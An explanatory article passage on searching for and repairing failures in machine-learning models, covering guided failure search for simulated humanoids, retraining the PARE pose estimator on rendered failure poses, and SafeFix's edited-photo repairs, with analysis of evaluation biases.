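Random testing would take 77 hours on average to find one fall by the humanoid. The guided search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Even with the predictor, estimating how often the humanoid falls took about 450 times as many runs as finding one fall, because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure.

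The method assumes that weak agents fail in ways related to how the final agent fails. If the final agent fails in a new way, the predictor may rate that failure as low risk, and the estimated failure rate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running ordinary random tests and using their result if they find several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

None of this can turn the success rates for faces and poses into failure rates. Those agents drew from narrow bell curves that leave nearly all of the space untested, so a failure elsewhere would almost never appear but would have an enormous weight if it did. The random samples don't give real-world rates either. Ruiz and colleagues found one or two failures in 1,000 faces, but they drew the faces uniformly, so extreme noses and jaws were as common as average ones. To estimate real-world rates, a tester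 would need to know how often each kind of face or pose occurs where the model will be used. Poses in a gym, for example, differ from poses in an office.

### Training on the failures

Liu and colleagues used the failures they found to improve the models. They ran 40 search agents, drew 500 poses from the region around each failure, and added images of these poses to the original training data, making up 10% of the mix. They then trained the model further and repeated the process. The search began with common poses and plain conditions and moved on to rarer poses, confusing clothes and crowded backgrounds.

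The next table gives PARE's errors on real images after several versions of this training. "Easy" uses only the first kind of search, "hard" uses only the last, and "random" uses the same number of poses drawn from the whole space.

| Extra training | 3DPW | Dancers | Dancers in extreme poses | Agents that still find a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8 mm | 99.2 mm | 117.5 mm | 75.3% |
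| Random | 79.8 mm | 95.1 mm | 115.5 mm | 69.5% |
| Easy | 74.4 mm | 105.1 mm | 129.8 mm | 65.4% |
| Hard | 81.2 mm | 86.9 mm | 107.1 mm | 46.7% |
| Easy to hard | 77.5 mm | 87.4 mm | 109.8 mm | 48.4% |

The full version reduced the error on the dancers by 11.7 mm, compared with 4.1 mm for random poses. This is better evidence of transfer than the matched pictures, because training on failures that came only from the renderer probably wouldn't help with real dancers. But random poses account for about a third of the gain on the dancers and nearly half of it on 3DPW, so some of the benefit comes from more training or adding rendered images. It is also unclear from the paper whether the random images had the same mix of clothes, backgrounds and body directions as those in the full version.

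Easy training gave the best result on 3DPW, as good as training on 3DPW's own videos, but it made the model worse on the dancers. The paper also reports the error after rotating and rescaling the estimated skeleton to fit the true one as closely as possible. By this measure, easy training helped on the dancers too, reducing the error from 62.4 to 60.0 mm. The limbs were therefore in better positions relative to one another, which suggests that the model got worse at estimating the body's overall direction or size.

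The extra training from the easy search probably biased PARE towards people who face the camera. Every body in that search faced the camera, apart from a slight tilt, while nine cameras surrounded the dancers. In the hard search, bodies could turn by up to 72 degrees to either side, and the harm didn't appear. A developer who checked only 3DPW would have chosen the easy version and released a model that was worse at seeing people from the side.

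### Repair with edited photographs

*SafeFix* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) creates images for repairing a model by editing real training photographs instead of using a renderer. The program looks for groups that make up less than 5% of the images and on which the model's accuracy is at least one percentage point below average. When a ResNet-18 had to decide whether a person in a photograph was wearing lipstick, the weak groups included people with red hair, brown skin or a sad expression.

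The program uses an image generator to change those features in a training photograph while keeping the outlines and the label. A vision-language model then checks that the new features are present and that the label is still right, and rejects 20% to 30% of the pictures. The team retrains the classifier on the original photographs and the accepted edits. With 1,000 edited pictures added to 80,000 originals, the ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 90.7% to 91.7%, and the number of weak groups fell from ten to four.

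On a second task with ten kinds of object, adding just 100 pictures raised accuracy on pink objects from 69.9% to 74.8% and on objects with a fabric texture from 65.9% to 75.6%. The number of weak groups fell from 13 to seven. These gains are less certain than they look because the groups may be small. The percentages are consistent with 103 pink objects, which would mean five more correct answers, and with as few as 41 fabric-textured objects, which would mean four more. Overall accuracy rose by 2.3 points, or about 59 of the 2,600 test images, so most of the improvement was outside the two groups the team had tried to repair. Some of the improvement may be chance variation between training runs.

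Xu and colleagues also used the same images to find the weak groups and to measure how much the repair helped. A group chosen for its low score will often score higher the next time even if nothing has improved, for the same reason that a search overstates the worst simulated errors. Separate test images would remove this bias.

A classifier based on CLIP did poorly on people with yellow hair but not on people with red hair. Adding edited pictures with yellow hair raised accuracy on that group by 5.1 points. In the most useful control, adding pictures with red hair lowered accuracy on that group by 0.8 points. More images of a rare group don't necessarily help, so it is worth finding out first where a model fails.

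### Searching the repaired model

Nearly half of the agents still found a failure in PARE after all the extra training.

Testing the repaired model only on the old failures would have made the repair look more successful, because the model had just trained on those cases. Uesato and colleagues saw this with their humanoids. One of their searches restarted each agent from the positions that had made it fall during training. The search found no failures for one of the five agents, although that agent still fell from other positions. Retraining can also create new failures, as happened with the easy version of PARE on the dancers.

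A search with the same renderer isn't a fully independent test of the repaired model, because the model has now trained on that renderer's images. This effect seems small for PARE, since training on random poses from the same renderer lowered the agents' success rate by only 6 points, compared with 27 for the full method. A tester could reduce it further by keeping some clothes, backgrounds and failure regions out of the training. The evidence for transfer may also need updating, because retraining a system can change which differences between simulation and reality matter, as Lambertenghi and colleagues note in their 2026 review.

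Replacing a model calls for a new search even more clearly than retraining it does. The four pose models that Liu and colleagues examined date from 2018 to 2021. Meta's SAM 3D Body has an average error on 3DPW a third lower than PARE's, but PoseExaminer's published results don't cover it. The lower average doesn't show which of PARE's failures remain in SAM 3D Body, so thin bodies, high cameras and small obstructions could be worth testing again. The 90 mm threshold would be more meaningful than it was for PARE, since it is 1.6 times SAM 3D Body's ordinary error. SAM 3D Body doesn't use the SMPL body model, so the tester would first have to match its joints to SMPL's.
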